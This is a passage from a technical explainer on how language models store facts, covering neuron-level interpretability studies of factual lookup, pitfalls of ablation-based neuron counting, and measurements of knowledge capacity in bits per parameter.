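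In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns.

Silencing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the grammatical and ungrammatical word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and data set. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

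That conclusion depends on a strict definition of knowledge, and finding neurons for grammar doesn't rule out neurons for facts. The more useful result is that a method tuned to return a few neurons will do so for different kinds of behavior, even when the rest of the model largely determines the answer.

### A lookup table for 1,500 athletes

A more thorough approach is to trace a lookup from the name to the answer. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (Neel Nanda and colleagues) attempted this in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about the golfer Tiger Woods.

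The 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players were selected from a larger list because the model gave the right sport for each a probability above 50%. This threshold was meant to limit the number of lucky guesses, but some may remain, because a model that guesses among three sports will be right about a third of the time.

The team then removed as much of the model as they could without losing the answers. They found that one attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name, so they replaced everything from that layer on with a linear decoder built from the head's weights. They also removed most of the attention layers and the text before the name.

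| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Layers 0–15, then the linear decoder | 98% |
| Name-only prompt, attention only in layers 0 and 1, MLP layers up to 15 | 94% |
| The same, but MLP layers only up to 6 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |
| Two-token names only: a first-name vector plus a surname vector, then MLP layers 2–6 | 86% |

The last row covers a different set of names, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It describes the version the team tried to explain. The input is the sum of two name vectors, the output is a sport, and between them are only five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

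Since the name alone is enough, the model seems to retrieve the sport whether or not the prompt requires it. The team describes the result as a *multi-token embedding*. The early MLP layers produce a single vector for the whole name "Michael Jordan", like the vector a model has for each token, and later layers can read his attributes from it linearly. This fits the earlier evidence that one linear map per relation can often recover an answer from the subject's vector.

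The lookup can't be linear. If a score for basketball were a linear function of the summed name vectors, the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. So if both real players scored above some threshold, at least one of the invented names would too. The neurons therefore have to compute something like a logical AND of the first name and surname.

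### Does each neuron recognize the name by itself?

Under the first of the Google DeepMind team's two hypotheses, *single-step detokenization*, many neurons in layers 2–6 each perform this AND directly on the name tokens and then output all the facts the model has stored about the athlete. This allows for superposition, unlike a scheme with one neuron per athlete, because a neuron can respond to several names and a name can activate several neurons. The team tested three consequences of the hypothesis.

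If every neuron works directly from the name, the five MLP layers shouldn't need one another's outputs. The team tested this by replacing the signal from one layer to another with its average, while leaving intact the earlier layer's signal to the attention heads that read the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the signal came from layer 2. This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, but layer 2 could still be making a fixed change to the name vectors, such as doubling the surname, that later layers rely on without using it as an intermediate result.

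The same neurons should also matter for every fact about one person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and the year he entered the NBA draft. They replaced each neuron's activation in layers 2–6 with its average over all athletes, one neuron at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each answer.

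For nearly every pair of facts, the two sets of changes had very low correlation. The one moderate correlation was between Jordan's draft year (1984) and a year he played in the Olympics (1992). This is strong evidence against neurons that recognize Jordan and output all his attributes.

It is weaker evidence against a single rank-one term for everything about Jordan. In a linear associative memory, removing one neuron removes its contributions to both Jordan's term and the cross-talk from all other facts. If keys and values are random and one rank-one term stores two attributes of a subject, the correlation between the changes for the two attributes is about 2/(2 + n/d), which is only 0.09 for n = 50,000 facts and Pythia's d of 2,560. Each neuron's effect is then mostly cross-talk, and the shared term is visible only in the summed effects of thousands of neurons.

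The last test checked whether the neurons that pass the sport to later layers perform the AND themselves. For any quantity in the model, the team defined a *non-linear excess*:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{all other names})$$

Each E is the average of the quantity over the names described. If the quantity is linear in the two name tokens, the excess is zero. If the quantity is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, the excess is 1.

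Before the non-linearity, Sanderson's neuron has a value of 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 for other Michaels and other Jordans, and −1 for everyone else, so the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. The non-linearity turns −1 into 0, which raises the excess to 1. The neuron therefore does all of the recognition itself, because if an earlier layer had already recognized the name, the excess would be present before the non-linearity.

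In Pythia, the neurons' own non-linearity accounted for a median of about 23% of the excess. Most of the recognition had usually happened in earlier layers. The calculation required several subjective choices about filtering and averaging, and the team was cautious about relying on it. However, the result is consistent with the damage caused by cutting the connections between layers.

### Hash and lookup

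The second hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, is that the model works in two stages. The first layers scramble each name into a vector that is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for all other names, even those that share a first name or surname. The term comes from hash functions, which turn similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Later layers then look up the scrambled vector. For instance, a neuron whose input weights are the sum of the vectors for all baseball players could respond only to those players.

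The strict version of the hypothesis, that the first stage is pure scrambling, is false. If it were true, the stage's output would contain no more information about sports than the name tokens do, and a linear probe should become accurate only once the lookup begins. Instead, the accuracy of the team's probes rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling should also treat known and unknown names alike, but the early MLP layers produced longer output vectors for known names.

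Some evidence supports a weaker version. If a layer were linear, its outputs for the two real names would add up to the same total as its outputs for the two invented ones. By this measure, most MLP layers were 60–70% of the way to losing all linear structure. The residual stream, which also carries the original name vectors forward, was about 30% of the way there after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6.

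Another test gave ambiguous evidence for hashing. The researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything in the subspace spanned by the other athletes' vectors, which took away about 60% of the dimensions. One neuron that responds to baseball players still distinguished them from other athletes slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.60. The remaining signal could be information specific to each athlete, which would support hashing, or it could be part of a "baseball" direction that the players share. If each baseball player's vector is that shared direction plus a lot of noise, the span of 1,500 noisy vectors may not fully contain the direction, so some of it could survive the removal.

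The team thought that the early layers mostly scramble names but also carry some information about sports, which later layers strengthen. They acknowledged that this version of the hypothesis is very hard to disprove.

### The baseball neuron

That neuron, number 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), was the clearest exception to the diffuse pattern. Its activation alone separates baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of 0.893. It also affects the output. Replacing its activation with the average over all athletes raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the geometric mean probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%.

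The neuron partly amplifies information that is already there. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it responds in part to the direction it writes. But after the team removed that direction and two others related to baseball from its input weights, its AUC was still 0.83, so the neuron also helps identify who plays baseball.

L5N6045 still isn't where any single fact is stored, because it responds to baseball players in general, much as a shared "plays baseball" direction would, and the model usually gets the sport right without it. It also isn't specific to baseball. In news articles, it was active mainly in text about baseball and sometimes other sports, such as cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links".

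The small number of facts seriously limits the whole study. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, or 33 for every athlete in the data set. The answers for the 1,500 athletes contain at most 1.6 bits of information each, or 2,400 bits in total, while the layers have roughly 260 million weights. Many different explanations of what the neurons do could fit so little data. The researchers also expected Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts in total, so a neuron that looks like noise across athletes might be important for capitals or films. Their failure to reverse-engineer the lookup doesn't show that it has no simple structure.

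### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit (a small part of a model that accounts for some behavior) needs no more neurons than it needs features from a *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a long learned list. Many researchers had turned to these features because they considered single neurons too entangled to interpret.

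The main comparison used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Each circuit received two scores. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains after replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. *Completeness* is the share that remains after replacing the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both scores.

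Two choices made the circuits this small. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream, a space with no natural axes. Switching to the neurons themselves made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. The researchers also used a method called RelP instead of integrated gradients, the kind of scoring that Dai and colleagues had used. RelP calculates each neuron's contribution after replacing the non-linear parts of the model with linear approximations. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

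Subject-verb agreement is a grammatical rule, however, and its circuit has to carry only one bit, singular or plural, so the same neurons can handle thousands of nouns. Looking up athletes' sports requires separate information for every name, so a small circuit for agreement doesn't imply a small one for this task.

Arora and colleagues also studied a task that does involve facts, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers, then manually excluded 12, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Scaling the activations of the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

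Most of the 23 neurons seem to represent the question or the form of the answer. They respond to words such as "capital" and "state", or help to output a capital city. The "Dallas" group has only two neurons. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is specific to Dallas. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. That neuron helps select which relation to answer, a later and quite different step from recognizing a subject in the first few layers.

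The 0.5% cutoff can also miss effects spread across many neurons. If 10,000 neurons each contributed 0.01% of the score, together they would supply all of it, but none would appear in the circuit. So 257 isn't a count of all the neurons involved in linking Dallas to Texas or Texas to Austin. This doesn't affect the agreement result, because the researchers checked that 200 neurons preserved the behavior.

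### A single neuron for a subject

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, that single neurons take part in the lookup itself. They looked for *entity cells*, neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and chose the neuron with the strongest and most consistent activation at the end of the name. They searched all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of the chosen neurons were in layers 0–5.

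Changing one neuron's activation could greatly affect the model's recall of facts about the matching entity. Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 lowered the model's score on facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 but hardly changed its score for Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

The researchers also replaced names in questions with the letter X and gave that position the average internal state for all entities. The correct answer was then among the top five tokens for 1.8% of the questions that the model could answer with the name present. Setting the neuron for the missing entity to a suitable value raised this to 63.3%, while using another entity's neuron left it at 1.8%. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, so the 63.3% figure is probably somewhat inflated.

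Some of these neurons may respond to a word in the name as well as to the entity. Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. But these neurons can't depend only on exact wording, because misspellings of Obama's name and translations of "Paris" mostly led to the same neurons as the originals.

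An entity cell is best understood as part of the key. It helps the model identify Obama, and other neurons can then supply his spouse or birthplace. Yona and colleagues suggest that the cells give access to "distributed factual circuits". A lookup could therefore use one neuron to recognize the subject and thousands to retrieve its attributes.

This is hard to reconcile with the results for Michael Jordan in Pythia, since a neuron that controls access to all his attributes should affect all nine facts. The models may differ. Yona and colleagues found much weaker effects outside Qwen2.5, even though all seven models they tested had candidate neurons in early layers. Google DeepMind's team also tested only layers 2–6, so they would have missed a neuron in layer 0 or 1. They replaced activations with an average, a far milder intervention than multiplying by −3.

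### What the count depends on

A neuron's apparent importance can depend heavily on the type of ablation. Replacing the baseball neuron's activation with its average raised the loss on baseball players to 0.284, while setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Average activations are often far from zero, and later layers have adapted to them during training. Setting a neuron to zero therefore removes both its information about a particular athlete and a constant signal that the rest of the model relies on. Reversing a neuron's sign goes further, because it replaces a signal for the entity with one against it. A large effect from reversal shows that the neuron can control the answer, but removing the neuron could have a much smaller effect.

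Using average activations can also hide neurons that matter. In the agreement experiments, the averages keep whatever all the sentences have in common, so a circuit doesn't need to include the neurons that supply it. For the same reason, neurons that detect "this is an athlete" could go uncounted in a data set of only athletes.

The count also depends on the threshold, as the earlier four-neuron example showed, and on whether the threshold applies to the answer or to its score. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the score of "basketball", which leads the best wrong answer by 4. Removing any one neuron reduces the lead to 3.99, and the answer changes only after we remove more than 400. If we remove neurons one at a time and count those that change the answer, we get zero, but if we count those that lower the lead by at least 0.005, we get 1,000. This is why the Pythia team preferred loss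 to accuracy for judging whether a component was important.

Other parts of a model can also compensate for a missing one, which researchers call *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall increased another attention layer's effect on the answer. It is unclear which of the two should count as responsible, because the second contributes less in the intact model but can partly replace the first.

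*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) disabled an attention head in Pythia-160M and examined how neurons in the last MLP layer responded. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most did so by lowering the right token's score less than it had before. Such neurons can make the head look less important than it is. Removing one of them could also raise the probability of the right answer, so a count of neurons that "change the answer" would include both neurons that raise that probability and neurons that lower it.

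Redundancy leads to undercounting even without compensation. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a paper on how models find IP addresses, cites earlier research that found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, meaning multiple neurons that carry the same fact. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. An experimenter has to remove both to see their role, but the 50,000 neurons in Pythia's five layers form about 1.25 billion pairs, and the redundant group could be larger than a pair.

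## How many bits of knowledge a parameter holds

Neuron counts are unreliable partly because the researcher has to find the right neurons first. A researcher can avoid this problem by training a model on facts of known information content, measuring how much of that information the model has learned, and dividing by the number of parameters. This gives the *capacity ratio*, in bits per parameter. The ratio limits how much of the model an average fact can occupy, though it doesn't show where any fact is stored.

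### Measuring capacity with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and drew a random biography for each.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |

The employer determines the city where the person works, so that city adds no information. Together, the attributes allow about 212 trillion biographies, and picking one takes 47.6 bits. A model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names are used. With N people, this takes about $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/N)$ bits per person, or 4 bits each for ten million people.

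Each attribute has 50 sentence templates, and the program that generates the text picks new templates and a new order every time a person appears, so the model almost never trains on the same wording of a biography twice.

The measurement is valid only if the values are random. If the data set were known in advance, someone could build it into the architecture, and the model would need no trained parameters. A lower bound is therefore possible only on average over all the data sets the random process could have produced. By the same counting argument that gave $\log_2 V$ bits per fact, a model that can learn any of these data sets perfectly must hold at least as many bits as it takes to specify which one it was given.

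Trained models make mistakes, so Allen-Zhu and Li proved a bound that uses the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. They add up the loss on the tokens of names and values and ignore the template's other words. A loss of p leaves the model as uncertain as if it had to choose among $e^p$ equally likely options. For example, a model that has narrowed 100 possible majors down to the equivalent of four has learned $\log_2(100/4)$, or 4.6, of the 6.6 bits. For whole biographies, the capacity ratio is

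$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

where P is the number of parameters, $N_0$ is the 160 million possible names, $S_0$ is the 212 trillion possible biographies, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average losses on a name and on all of one person's values. A model that knows only which names and values are possible has a ratio of zero. A perfect model has $p_2 = 0$ but still has $p_1 = \log N$, because the next biography could be about any of the N people.

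### Two bits after a thousand exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with a slightly modernized GPT-2 architecture and 1 million to 500 million parameters. An *exposure* is one appearance of a fact in the training text, in any wording. After 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models for each size of data set stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. If a data set contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned it almost perfectly. Depth and width made little difference, except that single-layer models did slightly worse.

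The ratio also stayed at 2 or above when they replaced the biographies with data whose attribute values were random strings, and varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of possible values from 10 to 10,000. So the figure probably doesn't depend on anything specific to birthdays and universities.

The models can also use most of these facts to answer questions. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned each model to answer questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The models answered about as accurately as they completed the original sentences, except for those right at the limit, whose accuracy fell by a factor of about 1.2.

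With 100 exposures, the ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and the architecture and the rest of the training data began to affect it. The approximate ratios below apply the reported losses to the standard figures of 2 and 1 bits per parameter.

| Setting | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2 | 1 |
| All MLP layers removed | 2 | less than 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts | 1.5 | 0.7 |
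| Seven eighths of the text is junk | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The result without MLP layers is surprising because much of the research on stored facts concerns those layers. Removing them removes their parameters, so the smaller model holds fewer facts in total, but it stores about as much per parameter. This agrees with the small experiments in which Nichani and colleagues could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters. Attention layers can therefore store facts at the full rate, but the result doesn't show how a model with both kinds of layer divides facts between them.

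Allen-Zhu and Li also mention removing the last layer of a nearly full model. The knowledge that remained could be much less than the other layers' proportional share, and they compare the storage to a safe with a combination lock. I am cautious about this interpretation, because removing a layer may make later computations fail for reasons other than missing facts.

The "junk" consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. It lowered the ratio for useful facts by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Adding a special token before every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the ratio was back to 1. The model therefore had room for the useful facts, and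 most of the loss came from slower learning.

#### Rounding the weights

The models used 16-bit numbers during training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits afterward had a negligible effect on capacity, so the facts took up a quarter of the bits in the 8-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Because the rounding happened after training, this result doesn't show that 4-bit weights can hold only 0.7 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training might need to account for the rounding to produce a good 4-bit model.

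### Why random strings give 3.6 bits

A different measurement gives a much higher number. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

The researchers define memorization as compression. If each token is one of 1,024 possibilities, storing it takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/16, an encoder that uses the model's predictions needs only 4 bits, so the model has memorized the other 6. As the data set grows, the total number of bits saved rises and then levels off at a maximum, which is the model's capacity.

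Morris and colleagues estimate that a parameter holds about 3.6 bits. In models with 1 to 8 layers and widths of 32 to 256, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit training and 3.83 for 32-bit training. Doubling the precision added only 9%, which fits the finding that rounding parameters from 16 bits to 8 loses almost no knowledge.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter mostly reflects what the two experiments count. Morris and colleagues count every token, and their model only has to continue a string from the exact tokens before it. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and values, although their models also have to learn the sentence templates and connect each person to the right values in any wording. Both measurements convert loss into bits, so partial credit doesn't explain the gap.

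One of their control experiments gives a rough idea of how large the uncounted part could be. They gave each person a single biography with fixed wording, using a random choice and order of templates for each person. Earlier work by the same pair found that questions can extract almost none of the facts learned this way, yet giving up extractability didn't raise the measured ratio, which stayed slightly below 2. There are $50^6 \times 6!$ ways to choose and order the templates, so each person's wording contains another 43 bits that the ratio leaves out. If the model memorized all of these bits as well, it would hold around 3.5 bits per parameter, close to the figure for random strings. This is only arithmetic, and the agreement could be a coincidence.

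The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more relevant for facts that a model can produce in answer to a question. It is well above the 0.72 bits that a linear associative memory can reach when it has to rank the right answer first.

### Capacity depends on parameters, not computation

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The one Allen-Zhu and Li tested used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. At 1,000 exposures, its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3, whereas it would have fallen by a factor of about 11 if it were proportional to the amount of computation.

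Looped models apply the same layers several times, so they do more computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography test on such models and found about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. Later work on ordinary training text is consistent with this. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model was compared with a model that had 2.7 times its parameters, with both using the same amount of computation per answer. The looped model came within about a point of the larger one on mathematics and reading comprehension, but the larger model stayed ahead on knowledge benchmarks. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) notes that the capacity results concern only the output after the last loop, so they don't show how early in the process a fact becomes readable.

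A recent experiment at first seems to contradict the idea that each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of random triples perfectly. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, a width of 19 was enough, and the attention and MLP layers together had only 4,617 parameters.

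Those layers can't hold all the facts. There were 16,640 possible answers, so the data set contained about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of the layers' 4,617 parameters, and a 32-bit number can store at most 32. The rest must be in the table of token vectors. Every entity in this experiment was a single token with its own learned vector, and the table held 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all data sets with at least 1,560 facts.

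In another experiment, the number of facts stayed at 9,216 while the number of entities varied. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model had far fewer token vectors and needed a width of 45. If the answers were again random choices among the entities, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. It seems to store facts in whichever parameters are available, with nearly the same number of bits in each.

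This is close to what Ravfogel and colleagues found when the learned vector for each subject contained its answers. A full-sized language model can't rely on its token table in this way, because its vocabulary is fixed and most names take several tokens. It has to construct a vector for "Michael Jordan" in its layers, and the facts take up capacity in the weights that do this.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

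If a parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, a model that knows many obscure facts must be large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this idea to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. The test started with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity, such as when a little-known museum was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. After ambiguous questions were removed, 1,311 remained.

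Li plotted accuracy against size for 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.910$). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from a fit to the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. A 90% prediction interval extends from the predicted size by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

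Part of this relationship comes from the design of the test. Li sorted questions into equal-sized tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. The first five reference models range from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters. If each one answers every question up to its own tier and none above it, accuracy has to rise by about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in size across that range. The informative result is that models from 19 developers fall near the same line.

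For mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters active per token did ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). This agrees with the biography experiments.

The estimates for closed models are much less reliable. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the first version of the analysis and found two serious problems. Contrary to the original paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero within each tier, which made small models look more knowledgeable than they were. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but they didn't have much confidence in the new estimate either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

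Li's revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, and it gives parameter counts as ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. Because accuracy rises slowly with size, a difference of five percentage points roughly doubles or halves the estimate. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 score 67.6% and 61.9%, which correspond to estimates of 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer more often, not to a smaller model.

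### From invented people to web text

None of these probes measures bits per parameter in a model trained on the web. The same straight line could appear whether every model stored about 2 bits per parameter or about 0.1. The amount of factual knowledge in web text is also unknown, so there is no total to compare with.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a limit matters in practice. Li found that open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 did not become noticeably more knowledgeable at a given size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points per month, with a confidence interval that included zero. The gain would have been about 1.3 points if knowledge per parameter had improved as quickly as performance on reasoning benchmarks. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this result in several ways, using the earlier data, and it held each time. One explanation is that models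 of a given size have little room for more facts. Another is that obscure facts have stayed just as rare in the training data, and the models could store more of them if they saw them more often.

The largest difference from the synthetic experiments is probably how often a model sees each fact. Every invented person appears the same number of times, while a fact on the web may be mentioned once or millions of times. Li's results suggest that frequency matters even among facts about the same subject. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. A famous bridge's name appears in every text about it, but few of those texts mention the year it opened.

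Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, under ideal training, a 7-billion-parameter model has the capacity to store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Basareh and colleagues cite a far more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters. But Lu and colleagues trained for only 50 to 200 passes over the data, and in their tests recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

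Web text also contains much more than facts. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. It can't memorize most of the text word for word, and facts share its capacity with grammar, style, reasoning and the passages it does memorize. But many real facts follow patterns, which take less capacity to store than random values. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is therefore best treated as an upper limit for arbitrary facts. The experiments behind it used models of at most half a billion parameters, so applying it to GPT-3 assumes that it still holds at 350 times that size.

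### From bits to rank-one terms and neurons

With that assumption, we can convert bits into the other measures. A random biography contains 47.6 bits apart from the name. At 2 bits per parameter, it takes up about 24 parameters' worth of the model's capacity, though it isn't necessarily stored in 24 particular weights.

Now compare this with the parts of a model of GPT-3's shape, which has 4.7 million neurons across its 96 layers.

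| Part of the model | Numbers it contains | Biographies that fit at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron's input and output weights | 24,576 | 1,000 |
| One rank-one term in an MLP output matrix | 61,440 | 2,600 |
| One MLP output matrix | 604 million | 25 million |
| Whole model | 175 billion | 7.4 billion |

Dividing the last row by the number of neurons gives room for about 1,600 biographies per neuron. This is higher than the figure in the first row because it also includes the attention layers and the token vectors. All of these numbers are calculated upper limits, and nobody has measured them in GPT-3.

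If such a model were full and used its capacity evenly, no fact could have a rank-one term or a neuron to itself. A dedicated rank-one term would take up 2,600 times as much space as the biography needs. A fact can still *contribute* a rank-one term, as every fact does in a linear associative memory, but the same parameters must also store thousands of other facts.

In their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained one of their models on biographies of 10 million people. It had 20 layers, a width of 1,024 and about 255 million parameters. They chose this size because the data set contains almost exactly 2 bits per parameter. The model has 81,920 neurons, or one for every 122 people. Its 20 MLP output matrices have a combined rank of at most 20,480, or one independent direction for every 488 people. Even if each neuron were reserved for one person, fewer than 1% of the people could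 have one.

The conclusion for GPT-3's shape depends on two premises, that the model is near capacity and that it spreads storage evenly. The first matters less than it might seem, because a model can be very far from full and still have too many facts to give each one its own neuron. If the model gave every biography its own neuron and stored nothing else, it would hold 4.7 million biographies, or about 0.0013 bits per parameter. At 0.01 bits per parameter, 1/200 of the measured capacity, it would hold about eight biographies for every neuron.

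The second premise, that storage is even, is less secure. The calculation limits only the average, so a model could store a few subjects very differently from the rest. Dedicating one neuron to each of 10,000 famous people would use only 0.14% of its parameters, and dedicating a full rank-one term to each would use 0.35%. The single neurons that Yona and colleagues found for entities such as Barack Obama are therefore compatible with a model at capacity, provided that it packs its other facts together much more tightly.

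## How an MLP can pack facts near the limit

A model that holds 2 bits per parameter stores far more facts than it has neurons, so most of its facts must share neurons. The measurement doesn't show how they share them. Some researchers have therefore set an MLP layer's weights with a formula instead of training them, then checked how many facts the layer stores. In a layer built this way, we know exactly where each fact is.

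### The cost of one neuron per fact

A layer that can store any assignment of V possible answers to F facts needs at least $F \log_2 V$ bits, because there are $V^F$ possible assignments. If each parameter can hold b bits, the layer needs at least $(F \log_2 V)/b$ parameters.

For a fixed b, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as F log V. Garcia and colleagues call a construction optimal if its parameter count grows no faster than this, ignoring constant factors.

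At the measured rate of 2 bits per parameter, a fact with 50,000 possible answers takes up about 8 parameters' worth of capacity. Giving that fact its own neuron in a model of GPT-3's shape would use about 3,000 times as many parameters.

Even if facts share neurons, a layer that has to output each value vector exactly needs on the order of dF parameters, because it must match d numbers for each of F facts (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*). To get from dF down to F log V, a construction has to use the fact that the right answer only needs to score highest, which is also what made the linear associative memory efficient.

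### A linear memory on top of non-linear features

A linear memory has a different problem, which is that its capacity can't grow past a limit set by d. Without a non-linearity, the two matrices of an MLP layer multiply out to a single d × d matrix, however many neurons lie between them. For d = 1,024, the limit is about 48,600 one-to-one facts.

Garcia and colleagues avoid this limit with a *gated* MLP layer, a type that many current models use. Each neuron in a gated layer has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of the two results, usually after one of them has passed through a non-linear function. The construction leaves that function out, because the product is already non-linear:

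$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A and G are m × d matrices, where m is the number of neurons, so φ(x) is the vector of neuron activations. Garcia and colleagues fill A and G with random numbers, scaled so that φ(k) has length about one for a key k of length one. Then they store the facts in B as a sum of outer products:

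$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_{f(i)}\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

Here f(i) is the index of the right answer for key i. This is the linear associative memory again, with φ(k) in place of k.

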